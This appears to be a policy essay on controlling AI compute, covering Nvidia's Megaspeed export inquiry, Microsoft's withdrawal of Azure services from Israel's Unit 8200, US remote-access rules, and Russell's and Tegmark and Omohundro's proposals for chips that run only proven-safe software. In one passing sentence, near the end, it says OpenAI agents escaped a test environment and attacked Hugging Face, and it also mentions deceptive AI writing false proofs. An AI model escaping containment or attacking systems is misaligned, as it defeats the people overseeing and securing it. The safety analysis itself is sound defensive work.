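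A useful test is whether the buyer has enough electricity to run the chips. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other overheads, so a buyer of 10,000 needs about 14 megawatts. If the buyer's data centre has only 5 megawatts, it can run about 3,600 of them, and the seller should ask where the other 6,400 are going.

After delivery, inspectors can visit the site and match the serial numbers on the chips with the sales records. They have to see every chip or a random sample, because a buyer who chooses which chips to show can present only those that match the records. Inspectors also can't tell from a count who is using the chips. Representative Jim Himes, who is due to chair the House Intelligence Committee, made this point about Megaspeed in remarks that Yildirim (2026) quotes in *Nvidia Tries to Get Ahead of Jensen Huang’s Week From Hell*. He said the chips don't have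 to leave Malaysia or Singapore if Chinese users can reach them remotely.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026), the New York Times reported allegations that a Megaspeed affiliate had bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment. Other news outlets reported that chips supplied to Megaspeed were at data centres and a data-centre project in Shanghai. If those reports are right, Megaspeed or someone who handled its chips got around the US export rules.

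The US government is investigating the suspicion but has not publicly concluded that it is true. The Commerce Department began an inquiry in late 2024 and later passed it to the Justice Department. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation.

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, as Revell (2026) reported in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*. Megaspeed and six other companies in South-East Asia now need a licence for any item under US export rules, and officials will normally refuse one. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes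 that the department does not allege in the rule that any diversion took place.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a December 2025 statement quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), it said that the Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it over six months and that there was no evidence of illicit transfers. It has since hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A full list of serial numbers that the US government could check would be much better evidence than the company's denial.

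Nvidia reviewed where Megaspeed had deployed its chips and sent staff to the Malaysian data centres. It has said that the claims of diversion were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". However, Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026) quotes Huang's testimony to the Senate that the staff reported no evidence of diversion, but some equipment was still in boxes, and the staff got the impression that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes". When Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, learned of this, he stopped shipments to Megaspeed.

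Stopping them was a sensible precaution, and shows that Nvidia can drop a large customer on suspicion alone. But an inspection that left boxes unopened could not have disproved the claims. Nvidia could truthfully say only that it had found no evidence in what it saw.

Cutting off Megaspeed also did not stop it from importing more Nvidia chips. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Bloomberg's discovery of these imports. They do not prove that Nvidia broke its own rule, since the chips may have come from earlier orders or from other companies that sell servers containing Nvidia chips.

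### Who knew, and when

Accounts differ on when Nvidia cut off Megaspeed. Senator Mike Rounds said at the hearing that Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed in May 2025 and that Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list in June, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). US authorities also give June. But Sharpe Research's *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026), an analysis of the 183-page transcript of Teter's interview with House members, reports that he ordered the block in October 2025. The accounts may refer to different steps. If October is right, Nvidia may have kept selling to Megaspeed for months after investigators asked for its records.

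Teter and Huang also disagree about when Huang learned of the decision. Huang told the senators that he had learned of it later and could not recall when, while Teter told House members that he had informed Huang right away. Both men were under oath, as the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026) confirms for Teter. Faulty memory could explain the difference.

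Congress is investigating whether Huang's undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him, affected Nvidia's sales. The Information has alleged that the relationship helped at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips reach China. House members asked Teter whether Huang had wanted him to take up Megaspeed's case with the US government as a favour to Alice Huang. Teter answered that one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026).

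That answer leaves the question open and is not evidence that she received a favour. The committee's Republican majority chose which parts of the interview to publicise, but Sharpe Research checked 32 claims lawmakers made about the interview and found that the transcript contradicted none of them, though three did not appear in it. Huang denies giving her confidential information. Whatever the inquiry finds, a chief executive with a personal tie to a customer should not take part in decisions about that customer. Nvidia's other managers cannot keep him out of those decisions if they do not know about the tie.

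### The Senate hearing of 3 December

Huang conceded before the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but he insisted that Nvidia's direct partners, including Megaspeed, were not diverting them. His denial was narrower in his written statement, where he wrote that he did not think Nvidia had supplied restricted chips to anyone "it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China.

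A company can truthfully make that statement if it never looked hard enough to form a belief, so the statement's value depends on how well Nvidia investigated and what others had told it. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that a Republican senator is demanding the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which could show what the company had been told. Rounds asked when Nvidia had told the department that it was halting sales, and Huang said he did not know the details.

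Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang in her opening statement of having "repeatedly lied to the American people" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Reporters for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact concluded that several of his answers appeared to contradict his earlier statements (PBS News, *Fact-checking Jensen Huang's Senate testimony against his past comments*, 2026).

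Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the committee authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear on 17 December, and that senators also raised the possibility of subpoenaing Nvidia's board members.

### Nvidia's new compliance structure

Before these changes, it was unclear who at Nvidia was responsible for export compliance. In their House interviews, Huang and Teter both ended up describing the job as shared, according to Sharpe Research. On 30 November, three days before the Senate hearing, Nvidia announced a clearer division of duties.

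| Post or body | Reports to | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Chief compliance officer | Chief executive and board | Lead the compliance programme |
| Vice president of global intelligence | Chief executive | Run a national security team that assesses products, services and customers |
| Chief security officer (an existing post) | Chief executive | Oversee physical and computer security |
| National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee | Part of the board | Supervise both subjects for the board |

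Nvidia was still recruiting the compliance officer when it made the announcement. It also said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying a chip's identity and location. It promised to apply new US remote-access rules worldwide, which should help with the problem Himes described.

The board committee and the compliance officer's direct access to the board are probably the most useful changes, because a chief executive may have a reason to keep a customer. The vice president of global intelligence, whose team will judge customers, reports only to Huang. If that team finds a buyer too risky and Huang disagrees, the warning will have to reach the board another way.

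The team will already be assessing customers, so it could also collect evidence on developers whose AI is unsafe. However, Nvidia has described the team's task as national security, so an American lab that follows the export rules but cannot contain its agents might pass every check Nvidia has announced.

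## Microsoft's withdrawal of cloud services from an Israeli military unit

Most users of AI chips rent them, so the cloud provider is often better placed than the chip's maker to stop a harmful use. The provider owns the machines, meters each customer's use and can close an account without collecting any hardware. In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew cloud services from a unit of the Israeli military that was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The unit rented storage and AI services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, rather than whole AI chips, but a provider can withdraw access to chips in the same way.

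### The phone-call archive

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's surveillance agency. The Guardian investigated its use of Azure with +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and Local Call, a Hebrew-language outlet, and published the results on 6 August 2025. According to *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025), the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for giving the unit a separate, customised area of Azure. The unit then built a system there that collects and stores recordings of millions of mobile phone calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft said it had not known that the unit was storing civilians' calls.

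The article's headline, *‘A million calls an hour’*, which the French academics' group AURDIP kept when it reposted the text, indicates the scale. If each recording took up one megabyte, or about two minutes of speech at ordinary telephone quality, a million calls an hour would add 24 terabytes a day. Microsoft charges for storage, so it could see an account of that size growing, but it could not tell from the bill whether the files held phone calls or satellite pictures.

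Microsoft had already investigated once, after earlier press reports about the Israeli military's use of its products. In May 2025, it announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of service (Microsoft, 2025). The company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. Neither gap explains how the review missed an archive on Microsoft's own servers. The review may have been too narrow, since the complaints at the time were mostly about the targeting of people in the war.

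### The review and the shutdown

On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to examine the Guardian's allegations, with technical help from a consulting firm. By then it was under pressure from its own staff. PC Gamer's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military from some services* describes a year of growing opposition that included employee protests, campus occupations and shareholder discontent. Demonstrators gathered at Microsoft's Redmond headquarters on 19 August, and a week later a group got into the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft dismissed employees who had taken part.

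Smith told staff on 25 September that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit within the defence ministry. In the message, published as *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, he explained that the reviewers had examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages. They did not open any of the ministry's files because, he said, Microsoft does not read customers' content in this type of investigation. The records contained information about how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Smith wrote that the evidence supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting. Microsoft disabled the services on that basis while the review was still going on.

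Microsoft applied a ban on using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, which it says is part of its standard terms of service. Smith cited no numbered clause. In May the company had described its terms more broadly. Its Acceptable Use Policy and AI Code of Conduct require customers to keep human oversight and access controls, and they forbid any use that harms people or organisations, or that affects people in a way the law prohibits. The surveillance ban is easier to enforce than the general ban on harm, because Microsoft needed evidence only that the customer was collecting civilians' calls in bulk. To show harm, it would probably have had to connect a particular file with a particular injury.

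Microsoft disabled certain subscriptions but continued the rest of its business with the ministry. Smith said the decision did not affect Microsoft's work protecting the cybersecurity of Israel and other countries in the region. Amnesty International pointed out that Microsoft still supplied the ministry with other products, some of them for military purposes.

### What happened next

Unit 8200 seems to have lost some time and some tools when Microsoft cut off services, but to have kept its archive of recordings. The Guardian reported that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, well before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud, according to the excerpt in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to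 operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's questions.

Human rights groups wanted Microsoft to go further. *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (Human Rights Watch, 2025) introduces a letter, published that October, in which Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, Access Now and others asked the company to suspend all business that contributes to grave abuses by Israeli government bodies. If Microsoft has contributed to such abuses, it owes the victims a remedy under the UN Guiding Principles.

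The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, has also filed a legal complaint asking Ireland's Data Protection Commission to act against Microsoft, whose European headquarters are in Ireland. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland* quotes the group's unproven allegation that processing the data "facilitated war crimes". A ruling against Microsoft could mean that a host in Europe is responsible for the data a customer stores, even if the customer alone decided to collect it.

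### How much a host can do

Microsoft acted fairly quickly, disabling the services about seven weeks after the Guardian's article appeared. It could also act selectively, cutting off one unit's storage and AI tools without affecting the ministry's defences against hackers. Refusing to sell chips is much cruder, because a buyer can use any chips it does get for any purpose.

The shutdown came nearly four years after Sariel's meeting with Nadella, and only after journalists had publicly described the archive. Smith thanked the Guardian and explained that its sources had information Microsoft couldn't see because of its privacy commitments. This only partly explains the delay, because Microsoft eventually relied on evidence in its own accounts and emails. The reviewers learned from the Guardian's article which unit, country and kind of data to look for. A host could do some of this unprompted.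 Without opening any files, it can notice that a surveillance agency's storage is growing by terabytes a day, ask what the data is, and stop the service if it gets no credible answer.

Smith and Jensen Huang draw opposite conclusions from running companies rather than countries. Huang told the Senate that the government sets policy and Nvidia complies. Smith wrote that "Microsoft is not a government or a country", and that like every company it decides what to offer its customers. Smith's view allows a company to act when no law covers the matter. It also lets a foreign company switch off part of an army's intelligence system on evidence that the public cannot examine. A government that disapproves of Microsoft's judgement therefore has good reason to build its own cloud. Defenders of Unit 8200 could add that intercepted calls help to prevent attacks, but that argument supports monitoring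 suspects much better than it supports recording a whole population.

A customer that can move to Amazon is under less pressure to change what it does. Only a rule that binds every provider would prevent such a move, but the rules governments have considered so far mostly concern who the customer is.

### Proposals to identify cloud customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers (*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). Providers would also have had to determine whether those customers were using American data centres to train AI models, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024). The proposal drew on two executive orders, one from 2021 about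 foreign hackers and one from 2023 about AI. The bureau had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the AI order.

The privacy objection is that a provider must check all its customers to find out which are foreign. The proposed records included names, addresses, sources of payment, phone numbers and the internet addresses from which customers logged in. Together these show who is working, on what scale, when and from where. Thieves could steal the records and governments could demand them, and a journalist or dissident who rents a small server would have the most to fear. The objection is strong against the 2024 proposal, which covered all kinds of cloud infrastructure, but much weaker against a check that applies only to customers renting hundreds of AI chips, because nearly all of them are companies that already sign contracts in their own names.

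Microsoft knew that its customer was the Israeli defence ministry but did not know how its services were being used, so identity checks would not have helped with Unit 8200. To find out how customers use its services, a host has to question them or monitor their workloads, and monitoring intrudes on privacy far more than recording a name does.

The Cloud Security Act, a June 2026 bill by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said that it would give companies the "legal clarity" to do so. Voluntary reporting avoids a general duty to collect data, but a provider that doesn't want to lose a large customer can stay silent.

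### The Remote Access Security Act

The US Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 that providing computing power through a cloud was not subject to American export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not legally buy an AI chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia.

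The *Remote Access Security Act*, which the U.S. House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026, would give the Commerce Department explicit power over such rentals. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind most American controls on commercial technology. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network from a different location, but only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Because the bill covers "negligent" as well as deliberate access, it would give providers a reason to find out who their customers are, but it would not change the standard for criminal liability.

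The bill leaves it to the department to write any rules that ban rentals or require identity checks, and the department would have to keep two congressional committees informed as it did so. The bill's effect would depend largely on those rules. A rule for large clusters would affect few people, but the bill sets no minimum amount of computing.

The House passed the bill 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which also has a companion bill that Senator David McCormick introduced in December 2025. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed the House bill in that committee in August 2026. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them or includes their text in another law.

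### The rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department issued a rule without waiting for the Senate. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre if they know that it will provide a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant amount as 12 million points of "total processing performance". A chip's points are its rated speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on.

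- one H100: about 990 × 16 bits ≈ 15,800 points
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At the practical speed of 4×10^14 operations a second, 760 H100s would need about ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers rentals far smaller than a leading AI company needs for training. It counts linked data centres as one, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between two buildings. A customer might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, which would work poorly for training one large model but well enough for inference.

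An operator can hardly comply with the rule without learning who ultimately owns its customers, although the rule is not written as an identity check. Data centres already serving the listed companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The department is taking public comments until 19 January and could still change the details.

The rule controls exports, so it does not cover chips in the United States. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, cites an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that American data centres provide about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips. ByteDance probably accounts for most of that. The researchers expect it to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, but their range runs from 10,000 to 200,000, so the figure is little more than an informed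 guess.

Rogelberg reports that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation, thinks Chinese companies probably avoid renting from American data centres anyway, because Washington can gather intelligence more easily there. On that view, the US government would lose some of its knowledge of what Chinese developers do if it closed the gap. The Remote Access Security Act would allow the department to close it, because the bill's definition depends on where the user is and so also covers a chip in Virginia.

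## Stuart Russell's proposal for chips that check software before running it

Export rules and cloud checks depend on knowing who is using a chip and for what. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has proposed a chip that would check the software instead. It would run only programs that came with evidence of their safety, regardless of who owned the machine.

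### What Russell has proposed

The proposal takes up the last page of *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, which he submitted to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. Most of the testimony is about regulation and safety research. Near the end, he wrote that safety research would not stop people who deliberately run an unsafe system, and that policing the spread of software seemed "essentially impossible".

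Russell chose hardware because software is so easy to copy. *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), Stellar Moments' summary of a webinar he gave that January, reports his point that anyone can copy a malicious program at no cost and publish it anonymously, while making chips takes hundreds of billions of dollars of equipment and tens of thousands of engineers. People who received a stolen model would still be unable to make the chips needed to run it.

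Russell described two stages. At first the hardware would only check that an authorised software producer had signed the program, much as many web browsers already do. Later the program would come with a proof of its safety, which the hardware would check. Unlike today's computers, which run anything they don't recognise as malicious, his "type-B machines" would run only software they could establish was safe. He called the switch "a huge lift" for governments, industry and users, and suggested that software companies could hasten it by releasing new versions that work only on type-B machines.

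Russell has since repeated the idea more than he has developed it. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), prepared for a Senate forum that December, contains one sentence on the hardware, which refers back to his July testimony. Two years later, Whitworth reported in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* that Russell considered chips of this kind the most promising way to prevent unsafe AI, though hard to build. According to Stellar Moments, Russell said at the webinar that the hardware architects, security experts and others he had consulted were "reasonably optimistic". He does not appear to have published a design or a cost estimate.

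It is also unclear which machines he has in mind. The testimony refers to computer hardware in general, which would include laptops, while Whitworth's article mentions only AI chips. At the webinar Russell hoped that the scheme would gradually eliminate malware, which would require it to cover ordinary computers too. A version for AI chips alone would be far easier to introduce, because it would involve fewer manufacturers, owners and programs.

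### How a program carries its proof

For the second stage, Russell's testimony cites Necula's 1997 paper *Proof-Carrying Code*, on a technique of the same name. The paper considers a computer that receives a program from a stranger and has to decide whether to run it.

1. The owner of the computer publishes a safety policy, a set of exact rules about what a program may do.
2. The developer writes the program and a proof that it will obey those rules on every run.
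3. The computer works out from the program itself which statement needs proving, so the developer cannot attach a valid proof of something else.
4. A small checker goes through the proof. Every line must be an accepted starting point or follow from earlier lines by a permitted step, and one bad line is enough for rejection.
5. If the proof passes, the computer runs the program as often as it likes without checking again.

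In Russell's scheme, the chip would check a program's safety proof before running the program. If someone altered the program after proving it safe, the old proof would usually no longer fit, and the chip would reject the program. Necula points out that if the proof does still fit, the altered program is safe too.

A common safety property is that a program never writes outside its own memory. Take a program that may write only to memory cells 0 to 99, and whose job is to set them all to zero. It keeps a counter, *i*, which starts at 0. In each round, if *i* is less than 100, the program writes a zero into cell *i* and adds 1 to *i*. Otherwise it stops. The proof rests on the claim that *i* is between 0 and 100 at the start of every round:

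- At the beginning *i* = 0, so the claim is true.
- The program writes only if *i* < 100. Together with the claim, this gives 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 99, so the cell is a permitted one.
- After the write, *i* + 1 is between 1 and 100, so the claim is true again for the next round.

These three steps cover every round, and they would also work for a million cells. Suppose the programmer mistyped the condition as "*i* is at most 100". The program would write to cell 100, which may belong to another program. The statement to be proved would be false, so nobody could supply a valid proof and the chip would refuse to run the program. Hackers often break into computers through mistakes like this. Necula worked through a similar but longer proof for a machine-code program that adds up a list of numbers.

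### Why checking is easier than finding

A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. With two possible symbols at each position, there are 2^100, or about 1.3×10^30, candidate proofs 100 symbols long, but checking any one of them means reading it once. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), the fullest proposal along Russell's lines, mentions a checker only 300 lines long for the formal language Metamath. The checker's running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

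The developer therefore does the hard part, finding the proof, and can use any amount of computing power or an untrusted AI to do it. A deceptive AI could write a false proof, but the checker would reject it. The search is much easier if the developer can split the problem up. Two proofs of 50 symbols have about 2.3×10^15 candidates in total, a tiny fraction of the number for one proof of 100 symbols. Programmers already divide large programs into small functions, and a prover can often handle these one at a time.

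### Proofs and signatures

A signature identifies who approved a program, so checking signatures relies on trust in the approver. Necula calls this a weak scheme because of its "dependency on personal authority": trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously. The signing authority can also reject a program because it comes from a competitor or a dissident. With proofs, every program would have to pass the same test, whoever wrote it. Russell prefers proofs partly because they avoid "cumbersome and potentially restrictive licensing authorities".

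At the webinar, he went further and said that the approach needs no central authority. Approving programs doesn't require one, but somebody still has to write the safety policy and revise it when it turns out to be wrong. A government that could change the policy inside every AI chip would have almost as much power as one that signed every program. It could, for instance, make the chips accept only programs that report on their users. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a higher layer of rules about how the rules may change, such as a voting procedure, but people would then have to agree on who gets a vote.

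### A property nobody can state

Suppose the policy said a model must never help anyone build a weapon. Formally, for every input *x*, the model's output *M*(*x*) must lie outside *W*, the set of outputs that help someone build a weapon. This is ordinary mathematics, except that nobody knows how to define *W*. An explanation of how to make a pesticide may help a farmer or a poisoner. A user can also split a dangerous question into twenty harmless ones. Chemists need to predict toxicity to keep poisons out of medicines, but Russell cites researchers who repurposed a drug-discovery model and within six hours had 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic.

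A regulator could avoid defining *W* by having a second AI model judge each output and counting whatever it flags as *W*. A developer could then prove that no output reaches the user without the second model's approval, but this proof would not show how well that model judges outputs.

The memory proof would not help here either, because a chip that checked only memory safety would accept both a translator and an adviser on nerve gas. The program that runs an AI model mostly multiplies numbers, and much the same program can run either one. The two differ in the numbers that make up the model.

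Russell has acknowledged this difficulty from the beginning. In his July 2023 testimony, he said that nobody knew how to write a useful criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten humanity's existence. In an interview with the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026), he contrasted AI with aircraft, for which safety is fairly easy to define: the plane shouldn't touch the ground unless someone wants it to. An AI system has countless uses and can do harm in as many ways.

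Russell therefore asks developers to prove only that their systems will not cross certain "red lines". The December 2023 statement lists self-replication, breaking into other computers, divulging classified information and defaming real people. In the Handelsblatt interview, he also named posing as a human and advising terrorists on biological weapons. Some of these are much easier to state formally than others.

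| Red line | What the formal statement has to define | What a developer might prove |
|---|---|---|
| Copying itself without permission | What counts as a copy, and every route by which one could leave | That the program has no route out of its machine |
| Breaking into other computers | Which connections the owner permits | That the program opens no others |
| Divulging classified information | The secrets, and every way to paraphrase them | That certain exact passages never appear |
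| Defaming a real person | What is true of that person, and what would damage their reputation | Very little |
| Posing as a human | What the user will believe | That every message carries a label |

In most rows, the provable statement is weaker than the red line. For example, labeling every message does not stop a chatbot from claiming that the label is wrong. Russell accepts that a system could meet all his requirements and still do harm.

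Tegmark and Omohundro reply that proofs are worth having even before anyone can formalise "don't harm humans", because some valuable properties are easy to state, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had first escaped from a test environment, and a proof that such an environment has no unintended exit would be useful. Such proofs would protect against escaped agents and outside hackers, but not against a chip owner who wants to misuse a model, which is the person Russell's proposal was meant to stop.

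Russell also wants to set maximum probabilities for some harms. At the webinar he suggested that society might tolerate an AI system impersonating a human once a month, but that the acceptable risk of human extinction might be one in 100 million per year. The memory proof shows that something never happens, whereas proving that something happens less often than a set rate requires a mathematical description of the users and the world as well as the program. Tegmark and Omohundro list the verification of probabilistic programs among the unsolved problems.

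### Tegmark and Omohundro's version

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, who works at Beneficial AI Research, wrote a paper that appeared about six weeks after Russell's testimony. They credit him with making a strong case for proof-carrying code and want to apply the method to many kinds of machine. They call a device that can act only within formally specified rules "provably compliant hardware". A graphics chip of this kind would run only programs with a suitable proof, and a drone would not take off without one.

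They illustrate the idea with a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. The AI that designs molecules would produce only designs it could prove safe. If the terrorists used another AI, the data centre's chips would not run it. If they got the design some other way, the DNA synthesis machine would not make it, and the drones would not fly. Several independent barriers are better than one, but each needs its own formal definition of safety, such as a definition of a dangerous sequence for the DNA machine.

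Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move to AI chips, the factories that make them and their supply chains. A global standard would require all providers of sufficiently powerful hardware to refuse to run any program that lacks a proof. The paper compares this to drug approval, in which a company must satisfy experts before it may sell a medicine. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest uses for such chips that do not require judging a model's behaviour, including programs that expire, programs that run only in certain places and chips that need a steady supply of digital tokens to keep working.

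The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI", where AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of task. The argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a formal system has a proof in that system. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AI may find that way, and would use it if it were malicious.

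The last step is weak because a way to violate a property can exist and still be too hard for anyone to find. Most encryption relies on this, since a key that opens the message always exists and an attacker could in principle guess it. A proof can also exist but be too long for anyone to find, so a system may be safe although nobody can prove it. Tegmark and Omohundro make a good case that proof is the strongest assurance available against a clever opponent, but they have not shown that every other kind fails.

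### Proofs about neural networks

Leading AI models are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers that no person chose. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" for easy formal verification. If a type-B chip required proof that a model never crosses a red line such as advising on weapons, it would probably reject every leading model today.

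They propose to stop deploying neural networks. Developers would use the networks to discover knowledge and methods, then have an AI rewrite the results as ordinary code with a proof attached. They argue that neural networks are powerful because they learn well, and that conventional code could do the job as efficiently once the learning is over. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) gives the example of a colleague who invents a better way to fly a rocket to the space station. People would ask him to write the method as a program and then verify it, rather than put him in the rocket to steer.

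That works for rockets because physicists know the equations. It is much less clear that a human or machine could write down how to translate a poem or recognise a sarcastic remark. Programmers spent decades writing rules for translation before neural networks outperformed them. The extracted code might be as long and messy as the network it replaced. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger share of their knowledge into code. The 2023 paper also warns that an AI may need human-level intelligence to rewrite all of its own knowledge, and some researchers think it would be too late by then. The paper's alternative is to have a second AI study the first one's network from outside.

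Russell seems willing to accept the consequence. In his testimony he wrote that providers must show that their systems meet the safety criteria, and "If that's not possible, so be it." At the webinar, according to Stellar Moments, he imagined an aviation industry that bred giant birds instead of building aeroplanes. The birds keep eating the passengers or dropping them in the sea, and the companies say they can't offer guarantees because they don't know how the birds work. He suggested that training a huge black box may be the wrong way to build AI.

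On this view, a chip that rejects today's models is working as intended. But hardly anyone would buy such a chip voluntarily, so governments would have to require it, which would ban the industry's main product from new hardware. The signature stage avoids this problem because an authority can test a neural network and sign it without proving anything, but it brings back the licensing authority that Russell wanted to avoid. Governments could therefore introduce the signature stage fairly soon for the models people use now, but doing without a central authority would require a different kind of AI.

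### The chips already in use

Under Russell's proposal, chips already in use would still run any software. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes the same point about a related design that adds a sealed second processor to an AI chip, described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). Manufacturers would build the full mechanism mainly into new chips, and older ones would run for years with limited guarantees or none. In May 2026 the world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. One in 2,000 of those would be enough to perform 10^26 operations in under ten months, and running a stolen model takes far fewer chips.

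Russell relies on software that works only on type-B machines to get people to switch. This would persuade ordinary businesses, which want the latest versions and would replace their chips after some years anyway. It would do little to persuade someone who wants to run a dangerous model, because that person needs only the model, some old software and some old chips. The protection would improve as new chips made up more of the world's computing power, so the proposal is better suited to models that need the newest hardware than to those that already exist.

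The proposal also depends on the chip industry staying concentrated. An American law would not oblige Chinese manufacturers, which already have a large share of their home market, to add a checker. If they left it out, buyers who disliked the check could buy their chips instead.

Even a correct checker protects a machine only if the machine matches its mathematical description. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026), which presents machine-checked proofs about software for governing AI systems, excludes hardware faults and compromised machines from its guarantees, as is standard for such work. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which someone hides a tiny component in a chip during manufacture. A rare instruction gradually charges the component until it gives the attacker access. The chip would be insecure even though every proof about its official design remained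 correct. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that detect tampering and designs that outsiders can inspect, and they list a practical theory of provably compliant hardware as an open problem.

### What researchers have built since

No company appears to sell an AI chip that requires a safety proof before running software. Progress has been in software, much of it from AI systems that write the proofs. Before these systems, proving a whole program correct took enormous effort, though researchers did it for seL4, an operating-system core, largely by hand.

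Tegmark reported results for what he calls "vericoding", in which a person writes the formal specification and an AI writes both the program and the proof. The AI systems succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Rust, a widely used programming language, and 27% in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. On the easier task of proving that an existing program meets its specification, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. These figures are from November 2025 and are probably out of date. A failed attempt wastes time but isn't dangerous, because the checker rejects it. A specification that leaves something out is more dangerous. Tegmark's group was also working with the Beneficial AI Foundation to verify the messaging app Signal.

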